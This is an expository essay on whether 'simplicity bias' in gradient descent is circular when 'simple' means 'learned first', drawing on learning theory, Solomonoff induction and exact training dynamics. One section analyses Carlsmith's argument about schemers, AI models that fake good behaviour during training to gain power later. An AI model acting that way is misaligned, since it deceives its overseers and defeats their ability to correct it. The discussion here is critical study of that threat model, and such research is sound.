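# Circularity in defining simplicity as whatever gradient descent learns first

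## What it means to say that gradient descent prefers simple functions

Simplicity bias is the claimed tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Researchers use the idea to explain why very large networks predict well on new data and why the same networks make characteristic errors. They do not agree on what "simple" means, and how informative the claim is depends on the definition.

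### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values, the output is a label such as "swan" or "bear", and the weights determine which label the formula gives each input. The architecture (how many layers there are, how they connect, and what operation each applies) determines the form of the formula. Each setting w of the weights yields one function, and the parameter-function map is the rule that assigns that function to w. Many settings yield the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

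Training begins with random weights and a set of examples whose labels are known. A loss function L(w) measures how badly the network fits those examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the vector of slopes. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. A training run passes through a sequence of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the learning order is the order in which the network comes to fit given functions, features or examples along that sequence.

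The training examples alone do not determine which function a network learns, because many functions fit any finite set of labelled points and differ elsewhere. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration of how much this leaves open. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones and trained ordinary networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also classified new images well.

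A network flexible enough to memorise noise could also fit the true training labels and still fail on all other data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) point out in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that such weight settings exist, yet ordinary training does not end up at them. Something besides fit determines which function is learned, and it is usually called inductive bias. "Prefers" is shorthand for this bias, meaning that gradient descent regularly leads to some of the available functions and not to others.

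### Two claims under one name

The claim can mean that a network fits simple functions before complex ones during training. It can also mean that the function the network computes when training stops is simple compared with other functions that fit the data equally well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) states the second version, that deep networks are "biased toward finding simple fits to the data", and adds that the bias is stronger in larger models.

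A small example from Nakkiran and colleagues distinguishes the two. They scattered points evenly over a disc, divided the disc into two classes with a wavy curve, and gave a tenth of the points noisy labels. Then they trained a network and drew its decision boundary, the line where its prediction switches between classes. Early in training the boundary was almost straight. Later it bent to follow the wave, and by the end it had also bent to fit the noisy points.

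If "simple" means "nearly straight", the learning-order claim is true of this run, but the final-function claim does not follow from it. The learning-order claim compares functions at different times in training, which fit the data to different degrees, whereas the final-function claim compares functions that fit equally well. The final boundary is the most contorted of the run. Whether it still counts as simple depends on how it compares with other boundaries that fit the same noisy points, and the early straight line does not provide that comparison.

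Nakkiran and colleagues make two separate claims. The first is that SGD favours simple classifiers during its first passes through the data, and the second is that the network retains what the simple classifier got right as training continues. Retention links early simplicity to good final performance, and it needs its own evidence. On their real datasets, they show that some linear classifier (one that divides the inputs with a single flat cut) agrees closely with the early network's predictions, but they caution that the network's own boundary may still be very complicated.

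Simplicity bias can also intensify late in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved this for small networks trained on data with an XOR-like pattern, where the label depends on whether two inputs agree and no single straight cut separates the classes. Their proof assumes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. They use "simplicity bias" to mean over-reliance on simple features, and they suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions than the final ones.

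Some authors mean a property of the parameter-function map instead. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as a preference for simple functions "even before training", meaning that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions more often than complex ones. This could be true regardless of what gradient descent does.

### What the claim is for

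The first use is to explain generalisation, meaning good performance on examples outside the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues break the usual explanation into three steps: training has some built-in way of choosing among the functions that fit, this way of choosing favours simple functions, and simple functions generalise well. They accept the first step but object that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single function that training returns. They know of no comparable theorem for single functions, so they think the newer explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem.

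The second use is to explain shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. Using the animal's shape could get nearly all of them right, but shape is the more complex feature. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) discusses a widely used dataset with the same structure, in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. A network that relies on the background does well on most of these pictures but fails on a water bird photographed against land, such as a duck in a field.

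So the same bias is used to explain both a success and a failure. This is consistent, because whether the simple function is the right one depends on the task. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bias can even keep a network from relying on unreliable cues, provided those cues are more complex than the reliable one. Both explanations, though, depend on the final-function claim, because a finished network's mistakes come from the function it ended with. The order in which it learned things matters only if training stops early or the early function has a lasting effect.

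### What "simple" has meant

Shah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the notion of simplicity in this literature "remains vague". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, collected the definitions in use and reported "no consensus". The definitions differ in content, but it matters more here that only some can be computed without training a network. A complexity measure is independent if it can be computed without using information about when training learns the function. Measures that involve no training are the safest candidates for independence.

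Shah and colleagues define simplicity without referring to what gradient descent learns first. They count the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to achieve the best possible accuracy with a given feature. One piece is enough if a gap separates the two classes, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line. The count is exact for data that an experimenter has constructed, as theirs was, but Paren notes that it is hard to obtain for other data.

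Frequency can also be measured without training a network. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, while a high-frequency one oscillates rapidly. If a function can be written down, Fourier analysis gives its frequencies directly. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, summarise the best-known result of this kind, by Rahaman and colleagues, as a bias toward low-frequency functions, which networks learn before high-frequency ones. Researchers continue to propose similar measures. For example, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates the network's function with polynomials and takes the degree of nonlinearity as its complexity.

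The most ambitious candidate is description length, the length of the shortest program or code that specifies the function. Its pure form is Kolmogorov complexity. For a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, K_U(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U compute f. No procedure can calculate K_U in general, so researchers use substitutes that they can calculate. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure borrowed from file compression. A function from n yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output can be written as a list of 2ⁿ answers. Lempel-Ziv complexity is calculated from that list, without training a network, and is low when the list is repetitive.

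Description length depends on the choice of machine, or equivalently of programming language. By a standard theorem, the values K_U and K_V for two universal machines U and V differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. The constant hardly matters for very long objects but can outweigh everything else for short ones, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence there is some machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity. A bizarre function is simple in a language that has a one-word command for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that there is no encoding-invariant fact about which individual models are simple. Carlsmith is more tentative in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, an essay on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He observes that people often dismiss the constant, and says it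 is unclear to him when that is safe. Description length can thus serve as an independent measure, but only relative to a language fixed beforehand.

Linear decodability only partly avoids the circularity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images into untrained networks with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could identify an object's colour, shape or texture from the network's internal activity. Colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Only the classifier had to be trained. But the score depends on both the feature and the architecture, so a different architecture could rank the features differently.

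Other definitions do require trained networks. Vasudeva and colleagues call a feature simple if models with far fewer parameters than usual can learn it effectively. On the bird photographs, a small network told water backgrounds from land backgrounds with 78% accuracy on test images and told water birds from land birds with only 60%, so the background counts as the simpler feature. Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold, because it would vary from task to task. A parameter count alone is not a safe substitute for this test. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, yet can produce every possible labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are.

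*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias through low-dimensional projections. A trained network shows the bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, so that replacing everything else in one image with the corresponding part of another leaves the output almost unchanged. The definition also requires that a second network, trained only on the remaining directions, reach high accuracy. Otherwise, the first network might be ignoring those directions because they contain nothing useful. One could count the directions a given function depends on without any training, but the full definition requires two trained networks.

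Even a measure based on description length can depend on how a network learns. Marty and colleagues start from Kolmogorov complexity and estimate it by prequential coding. They train a network on the first few examples, record how badly it predicts the next ones, retrain it on more, and repeat. The estimated description length is the total excess error, in bits, that accumulates before the network's predictions level off. By this measure, a simple model is one that the network learns from few examples. The estimate therefore still measures learning speed, but in examples rather than training steps.

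Paren suspects that these measures are highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions, since all of them reflect the information needed to describe the function. Carlsmith has a similar impression and adds that the agreement could have many explanations. Neither offers a measurement, and the exceptions include familiar functions such as parity, which reports whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. A one-line program computes parity, so its description length is tiny in any ordinary programming language. Yet changing any one bit changes the answer, which gives parity the highest frequency a function of bits can have. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) also calls smoothness "a very rough measure" of Kolmogorov complexity.

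Photographs also pose a practical difficulty, because nobody can write down the function that separates bears from swans, let alone count its linear pieces. Bell and Sagun trained a range of models to distinguish pairs of classes in a collection of small photographs and found that the hard pairs varied from model to model. The distance between the average images of the two classes, a crude measure taken from the data alone, accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. A better measure might account for more, but they saw no clear way to tell what will be difficult for a model without training it.

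If "simple" means whatever a network learns first, then the claim that networks learn simple functions first is true by definition. Carlsmith describes a similar move, which he calls "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis is treated as simpler just because it was more probable to begin with. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, has content only if something other than probability decides which hypotheses are simple. Likewise, the claim about gradient descent has content only if a measure other than learning order, fixed in advance, decides which functions are simple. Paren avoids the dispute over simplicity by adopting the term "availability" for how easily a model can extract and use a feature, which a less careful writer might call the feature's simplicity. Availability is distinct from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates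 the right label.

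## Why the claim becomes circular if simple means learned first

Nakkiran and colleagues wrote the learning-order claim down as a formal conjecture and left one term in it open. They needed a way to credit a network's success to some simpler function, and they built one from mutual information. For a classifier with predictions F and true labels Y, I(F;Y) is the number of bits that the predictions reveal about the labels. It is zero for blind guessing and one bit for perfect answers when two classes are equally common. I(F;Y|G) is the number of bits that F still adds for someone who already knows the predictions G of another classifier. The difference is the performance correlation:

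μ(F;G) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|G)

When F adds nothing to G, the second term vanishes and G accounts for all of F's success.

Conjecture 1 then runs as follows. There are functions g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, increasingly complex "under some measure of complexity", and times T₁ < T₂ < T₃ and so on, such that for each i

μ(Fₜ;Gᵢ) ≈ I(Fₜ;Y) for t ≤ Tᵢ

μ(Fₜ;Gᵢ) ≈ I(Gᵢ;Y) for t > Tᵢ

Up to time Tᵢ, gᵢ accounts for everything the network gets right. After Tᵢ, the network learns more than gᵢ accounts for but keeps what gᵢ got right. Nakkiran and colleagues say the conjecture is hard to show in general because the correct measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data distribution, the architecture and even the initial weights. They end the paper by asking which complexity measure SGD increases over time, and they hope for one that implies good generalisation.

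### How the definition guarantees the result

T(g) is the time at which training learns g, and C(g) is the complexity of g. The conjecture is that both increase along the list, so T(g₁) < T(g₂) < T(g₃) and C(g₁) < C(g₂) < C(g₃). If complexity is defined by learning order, with C(g) = T(g), the two chains of inequalities are the same. Then, as long as training has stages, no network, dataset or optimizer could make the "increasing complexity" part false.

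The claim can become circular even if nobody openly defines "simple" as "learned first". For any list of distinct functions g₁, g₂, and so on, some measure of complexity rises along the list, such as the one that gives gᵢ the score i. Saying that complexity rises under "some measure" therefore adds nothing if the measure may be different for every run. If a single measure had to apply to all runs, the claim could be tested, because two runs that learned the same two functions in opposite orders would refute it. They would not refute it if the measure may vary with the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

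For example, suppose a learner is trained on 1,000 points on a line, 500 on each side of zero. The correct label is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left. At first, the learner outputs 0 everywhere. At step 10, it starts using a lookup table that holds the correct labels of 250 randomly chosen points on each side, and it outputs 0 for every other point. At step 20, it replaces the table with the rule "output 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left".

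By any ordinary standard, this learner learns the more complex function first. The table's answers switch between 0 and 1 about 250 times along the line, while the rule's answers switch once. Almost any such table takes nearly 500 bits to specify, and the rule takes a few words of code. Yet the learner meets the conditions of Conjecture 1 exactly, with g₁ as the table and g₂ as the rule. The table gets 75% of the points right and provides 0.31 bits of information about the correct answers. It accounts for all of the learner's success up to step 10, and the learner still has those 0.31 bits after step 20, when the rule brings the total to one bit. If complexity is defined as learning time, the table is simpler than the rule, so the learner "learns functions of increasing complexity".

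The order-based definition also makes the claim about the final function trivial. Suppose training stops at the first function that fits all the data. The run never reached any other function that fits equally well, so each of those has a later learning time or none. If functions that training never learns count as infinitely complex, the function it found is automatically the simplest one that fits. Explaining the network's good performance by the simplicity of its final function then amounts to explaining it by the fact that training ended there.

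Parts of the conjecture are not circular. A network could improve on the easy and hard parts of a task simultaneously instead of learning in stages, and Nakkiran and colleagues remark that one might have expected this in advance. A network could also replace one partly correct function with another that is right about different examples, instead of retaining what it learned first. Staging and retention are therefore real findings wherever they occur, but they are not evidence that the early functions are simple, because the backwards learner shows both. The narrower claim about linear classifiers is not circular either, because linearity is defined geometrically, without reference to training.

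### What learning time depends on

Written out in full, the order-based definition carries five indices:

C(g; O, A, D, s, θ) = the first step t at which fₜ agrees with g on at least a fraction θ of inputs

O is the optimizer, A the architecture, D the training data, s the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, and θ the threshold for counting g as learned. Researchers who say only that one feature is "simpler" than another usually leave out all five.

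The choice of threshold alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in a single run a network's agreement with a colour rule reaches 80% at step 100 and 95% at step 900, while its agreement with a shape rule reaches 80% at step 300 and 95% at step 500. The colour rule then counts as simpler if θ is 80%, but the shape rule does if θ is 95%.

The random seed matters when several functions perform equally well. Nakkiran and colleagues studied a task where this is true of different linear classifiers, and they note that the one the network learns first could depend on the initial weights. If simple means learned first, one linear classifier would be simpler than another under one seed and more complex under a different seed, although the two differ only in the angle of their boundaries.

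Changing the data can alter the ranking without altering the features. In the example of swans and bears, colour is a useful cue because most bears are dark. If nearly all the bears in the training set were polar bears, a network would presumably learn to use colour late or never, and colour would become a complex feature by this definition. Changing the optimizer can also alter the ranking. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a spectral variant of gradient descent that finishes learning the weaker components of a target first, reversing the order of ordinary gradient flow.

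Under this definition, two laboratories can therefore publish opposite simplicity rankings and both be right, since each ranking describes only its own set-up. Neither laboratory can then correct the other, and "networks prefer simple functions" is no longer a single claim that both could test.

Description length also depends on the choice of language, but a researcher can fix the language before training, and the lengths given by any two universal languages differ by at most a constant. No such bound applies to two learning orders, because anyone can invent a learner that reverses a given ranking, as the lookup-table learner does.

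### Definition, measurement and hindsight

Learning time can still serve as an operational measurement of how hard a function is for a particular network, as long as the researcher goes on to test something other than the order that supplied the measurement. Measuring temperature by the expansion of a liquid isn't circular, because temperature also predicts other things, such as when ice melts. Similarly, a researcher could test whether the functions that one architecture learns early are also the ones that a different architecture learns from few examples, which could turn out to be false. The claim is circular only when someone defines simple functions as those learned early and then reports, as a discovery, that the simple functions were learned early.

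A measure can be computable without any training and still be chosen because of the result it is supposed to explain. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* defines complexity as the highest order of derivative that a function has, multiplied by that derivative's share of the total magnitude of all the derivatives, so a constant function scores zero. The formula doesn't involve training, but to justify it the paper cites findings that networks have trouble learning higher-order derivatives, and infers that functions in which such derivatives are large must be more complex. The measure can still support new predictions about other networks, but the findings that inspired it can't also count as evidence that networks avoid complexity.

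Simplicity has many measures, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) notes that they are not equivalent. If five measures each ranked two features by a coin toss, the chance that at least one matched the order in which the network learned them would be 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real measures probably agree with each other more than coin tosses do, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who picks the measure after seeing that order still gets some of the agreement from the choice itself.

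Leaving the measure of simplicity open can also protect a conjecture from data that doesn't fit it. When Nakkiran and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers in a smaller network, the stages were less distinct for the deeper of these networks. One of the two possible reasons they gave was that the number of layers may not capture simplicity perfectly. That may well be correct, but if researchers can blame the measure for every blurred result, they never have to treat any result as evidence against the conjecture.

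Defining simplicity as description length is still circular if the description language is chosen to fit the order in which the network learned. Take any learning order g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and assign the codewords 0, 10, 110 and so on. This is a valid code because no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. It gives gᵢ a description of i bits, so the network learned the functions in exact order of description length. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that every prediction method corresponds to some function that assigns description lengths, and so has a simplicity bias relative to some code. He adds that for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time that make the method count as an approximation to ideal simplicity-based prediction. He concludes that the advice to favour simplicity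 is meaningless without some restriction on which codes are legitimate.

### Trivial simplicity and simple goals

Carlsmith illustrates trivial simplicity with a murder. Suppose one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, and each is equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is much less probable and takes more bits. On the trivial notion, the first hypothesis is simpler only because it is more probable. Carlsmith calls this usage "some combination of trivial and misleading". He contrasts it with Occam's razor, which relies on an independent notion of simplicity and so could be false.

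Replacing "probable beforehand" with "learned early" gives the order-based definition. Carlsmith's related notion of "selection simplicity" is even closer to that definition. Under this notion, a set of possibilities is simple if it takes little work to land somewhere inside it. Gas molecules spread evenly through a box would be simpler than the same molecules crowded into one corner, because the even spread takes less work to bring about. But this is a fact about the very large set of evenly spread arrangements. A full list of molecule positions for one of those arrangements is no shorter than the list for a crowded one.

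The distinction matters for the argument Carlsmith is examining, which concerns schemers, AI models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, whereas a model that sincerely pursues the goal its developers specified must have that particular goal. Training that favours simple goals might therefore favour schemers, since it could select the simplest from a wide range of scheming goals. The argument needs one premise about what training favours and another about which goals are simple. If "simple" means "what training is likely to produce", the second premise becomes the claim that training is likely to produce scheming goals. This is already the conclusion, so the argument gives no reason to believe it. The trivial notion also blurs the difference between a large set of goals and a simple member of the set, as in the case of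 the gas.

An independent definition of simplicity at least allows the question to be answered either way. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of parameters (weights) that a network needs to encode something. In a rough calculation, he supposes that a model already has 2⁵⁰ concepts and needs only to point to one of them as its goal, which takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a scheming goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He doesn't put much weight on the picture of goals as pointers, but the calculation could have yielded a large number, whereas trivial simplicity permits no such calculation.

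An independent notion of simplicity may also imply things its users don't accept. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we would expect even a model trained only to collect gold coins to end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. A defender could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the model, but Carlsmith points out that the developers' specified goal is prominent in training too, so the reply also supports the case against scheming. The reply also moves back towards defining simple goals as the ones training produces, unless the defender can measure simplicity some other way.

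Carlsmith has a similar suspicion about a theorem that people cite for the bias. The Levin bound limits the probability P(f) that randomly chosen weights yield the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

In the bound, K(f) is the description length of f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f but includes the length of a description of the distribution P. If P has a short description, c is small, and a function with a long description must be improbable. A distribution contrived to favour one bizarre function must have that function written into its description, which makes c large and the bound useless. The bound is therefore informative when someone can describe the architecture and the distribution of weights briefly, in a language chosen beforehand. To one reader of a summary, the result seemed close to vacuous, because anyone who knows P can give short codes to its probable members,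 though he allows that he may be missing something. Those codes rely on knowing P, and c accounts for the length of its description.

### Learning time as a disposition

The best-known defence against this kind of charge comes from biology. Critics of Darwin objected that "the survival of the fittest" is empty if the fittest are defined as those that leave the most offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, biologists often invited the objection by defining fitness that way. In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. One organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a probability above one half of leaving more offspring. An organism can therefore be fit and still leave no offspring, for example if lightning kills it before it breeds.

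A defender of the order-based definition can make the same move. For a given optimizer, architecture and dataset, they can call g simpler than h if a fresh run is more likely than not to learn g first, or if g's average learning time over many seeds is shorter. A single run can then go against the ranking, so a researcher who estimates the ranking from fifty runs and uses it to predict the fifty-first may be wrong. The definition also no longer depends on the seed. This is an improvement, and it gives a clear meaning to "easy for this kind of network".

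The two versions of the definition are not equivalent, though, and each has its own problem. Suppose that a third of runs learn edges, then colour, then texture; a third learn colour, texture, edges; and a third learn texture, edges, colour. Edges are learned before colour in two-thirds of runs, colour before texture in two-thirds, and texture before edges in two-thirds. The more-likely-than-not definition then gives a cycle instead of a ranking. Averages can't form a cycle, but if even 1% of seeds never learn a function, its average learning time is infinite.

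Biologists ran into a comparable difficulty when they defined fitness as the expected number of offspring. A lineage that has two offspring every year multiplies by four over two years, while one that alternates between one and three multiplies by only three, although the yearly averages are equal. Sober (2001) discusses several such challenges to the definition and reports that Beatty had become a critic of it when he wrote with Susan Finsen ten years after the original proposal. They asked, among other things, why the definition should cover only one generation. Defining simplicity by average learning time raises a similar question about whether to measure time in steps, examples or hours of computation.

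More seriously, the general principle is still true by definition. If fitness is a disposition, "if x is fitter than y, then x will probably leave more offspring" only spells out what "fitter" means. If simplicity is a disposition, "networks tend to learn simple functions first" means only that networks tend to learn first what they tend to learn first. Treating simplicity this way makes only claims about particular functions and particular runs testable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers accept the biological principle as a necessary truth and think it can still be part of causal explanations. Perhaps it can, but then the explanation comes from the facts about particular organisms and environments.

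Dispositions like fragility explain things because something underlies them. Glass breaks because of its molecular structure, which can be studied without dropping the glass. The encyclopedia entry argues for something similar in biology. Suppose that past counts put the relative fitness of two populations at 7 to 3, but the next generation comes out even. Either chance intervened or the estimate was wrong. If earlier counts are the only evidence about fitness, we have to ask whether chance produced those counts too, and the same question arises for the counts before them. An independent way to assess fitness would stop the regress, such as examining how well the organisms' traits solve the problems their environment sets.

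This argument has less force for neural networks. A researcher can repeat a training run a thousand times with fresh seeds under otherwise identical conditions, which no biologist can do with a generation of wild birds, so chance errors in the ranking can be reduced. But repeating the run does not explain why the network learned edges before texture. An explanation requires a property of the functions or the data that exists independently of the order and would have predicted a different order if it had been different. The dispositional reply does not name such a property.

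### "Simple" as a harmless label

A defender might instead reply that researchers are free to define "simple" as "learned early by this kind of network". That is fair, and the label does no harm in a sentence such as "the background is simple for this model", provided that nobody infers anything further from the word.

One can check whether an argument draws further inferences from the word "simple" by replacing it with "early-learned" throughout and seeing whether the argument still persuades. The usual explanation of generalisation then says that training finds early-learned functions, early-learned functions predict well on new data, and so trained networks predict well on new data. The first premise is now true by definition, and the second is a strong empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Occam's razor no longer supports it, because the razor concerns simplicity in some sense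 independent of what is learned first.

If "simple" means "learned first", calling a function simple also doesn't give it the guarantees of classical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the theorems in that field concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. Flat cuts have less capacity than quadratic curves, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the error on the training set is probably close to the true error for every function in the class at once, whatever process generated the data, but there is no such guarantee for a class with infinite capacity. Being learned early is a property of one function in one kind of training, and it plays no part in the theorem.

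Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, dissects an argument in which the word "simplicity" had also taken credit that belonged elsewhere. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised an idealised method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence of bits. Feed random bits to a universal machine U as if they were a program. The probability that its output begins with the sequence σ is

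Q(σ) = the sum of 2^(−|ρ|) over all minimal programs ρ that make U produce σ

where |ρ| is the length of the program in bits, and a program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it would do. Sequences with short programs get high probability, so the method seems to favour simplicity. Solomonoff also proved that its predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is "effective", which roughly means that a computer can approximate its probabilities. Many writers put the two facts together and concluded that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

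Sterkenburg's objection rests on a later theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. They proved that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the predictors that average the predictions of all effective sources, giving each source a starting weight by some effective rule and then shifting weight towards the sources that predict well. Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in, after all", because the predictors, described this way, assume that the source is effective, and the proof shows that they succeed if it is.

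The success doesn't depend on this assumption. Any predictor that averages over a countable list of sources converges on the truth if the true source is on the list, and its total expected error is at most −log₂ of the true source's initial weight. If that weight is 1/1024, the error is at most 10 bits, whether or not anyone would call the source simple. Sterkenburg grants that effectiveness is a kind of simplicity in the weak sense that any assumption is, since every assumption rules something out. Showing that it is simplicity in a stronger sense would need a new argument.

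Calling functions simple because gradient descent learns them first uses the word in a similarly weak sense. One could say the same of the lookup table that the other learner began with. Solomonoff's predictors keep their guarantee without the word "simple", because the proof depends on the list of sources and their weights. There is no corresponding theorem that whatever a network learns early will work on new data, so the label doesn't explain why the network succeeds there.

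## Theorems that predict learning time from a quantity fixed in advance

A theorem can avoid the circularity if it uses a property of the target and the data to derive when a network will learn each part of the target. No one can do this for a large network trained on photographs, but mathematicians can solve the equations of training, at least approximately, for some small networks. The solutions contain a quantity that anyone could compute before training starts.

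### Two-layer linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operation between them. Its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, so it can compute only linear maps. But training is nonlinear because the weight matrices are multiplied together, and it shows long plateaus followed by sudden improvements.

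Suppose the first output in a dataset is always four times the first input, and the second output always equals the second input. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs has two components, with strengths 4 and 1. Singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into components that each pair one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs. A component's singular value λ, or signal strength, measures how strongly its two patterns go together in the training data.

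Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights, aligned so that the components don't interfere with one another. Let a and b be the sizes of one component in the first and second layers, so that θ = ab is its current size in the network's output. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = b(λ − ab)

db/dt = a(λ − ab)

Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, both grow slowly. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and with a suitable unit of time the two equations reduce to one:

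dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

The same equation describes a population growing towards a limit. At first θ grows exponentially at rate λ, and growth stops when θ reaches λ. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the solution for a starting value θ₀:

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

A component is half learned (θ = λ/2) at time ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ. If θ₀ is 0.001, that time is about 2.07 for the component of strength 4 and about 6.91 for the one of strength 1. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final size.

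This prediction isn't circular, because λ comes from the training data alone. If a network learned the weaker component first, the formula would be wrong about that network, and one of the assumptions would be false. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with simulated training on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The solution approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights and of a network with a nonlinear operation (tanh) between its layers, although they caution that the latter match is "likely to be problem dependent".

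### Signal strength and complexity

The theorem predicts the learning order without using complexity. Both components are rank-one maps, each of which maps a single combination of the inputs to a single combination of the outputs. In the example, each rule multiplies one input by a constant. Neither rule has more linear pieces, a higher frequency or a noticeably longer description than the other.

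Changing the units of measurement alone can reverse the order. If someone recorded the second output in units one-eighth the size, its values would be eight times larger and its component would have strength 8. The network would then half learn that component by time 1.12, before it half learned the one of strength 4.

The network's linear map as a whole does grow more complex during training. Its rank, the number of independent components it contains, rises from zero to one and then to two. The rank would rise in the same way if the network learned the weaker component first, so the increase shows only that the network learns the components at different times and doesn't explain which one comes first.

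The network also comes close to the best rank-one fit before its rank rises to two. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between each λ and its θ, it starts at 8.5 and falls to 0.5 once the network has learned the stronger component. Learning only the weaker component would have left it at 8. Rank measures complexity independently of the order of learning, so this is a real simplicity bias. But it depends on unequal strengths, because if both were 4, the network would learn both components together and there would be no rank-one stage.

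Depth changes the learning times but not the role of λ. For L layers with balanced and aligned weights, Jacobs and Burkholz give the equation dθ/dt = Lθ^(2−2/L)(λ − θ), in which each component still evolves separately. The optimizer matters more, since they show that the two-layer network learns its components in parallel under full-batch Muon, an alternative to gradient descent.

Nonlinear networks have comparable quantities. Tsoy and Konstantinov studied two-layer classifiers whose hidden units are nearly ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any direction in the input space, one can compute the average correlation over the training set between the labels and the output of a unit pointing that way. They proved that when the starting weights are very small, the units that line up with the directions of strongest correlation come to dominate. The time this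 takes is inversely proportional to that correlation, and the directions don't depend on how many hidden units the network has.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the duration of the first plateau for deep networks with smooth nonlinear units and a single output. The duration is inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector obtained by averaging the input times the target, and also depends on how many of the first layers start with small weights of size ε. It grows like log(1/ε) with two such layers, like 1/ε with three, and like 1/ε² with four, so in the four-layer case, making those weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau about a hundredfold.

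When a target contains several nonlinear features, they all begin to grow together, in proportions fixed by the target and the data. The time of the first escape is predictable, but the features have no learning order within it.

### Saddles and the number of units

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general theory in which complexity does have a role. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the loss has zero slope but would still fall in some direction. Gradient descent slows near a saddle, so the loss plateaus.

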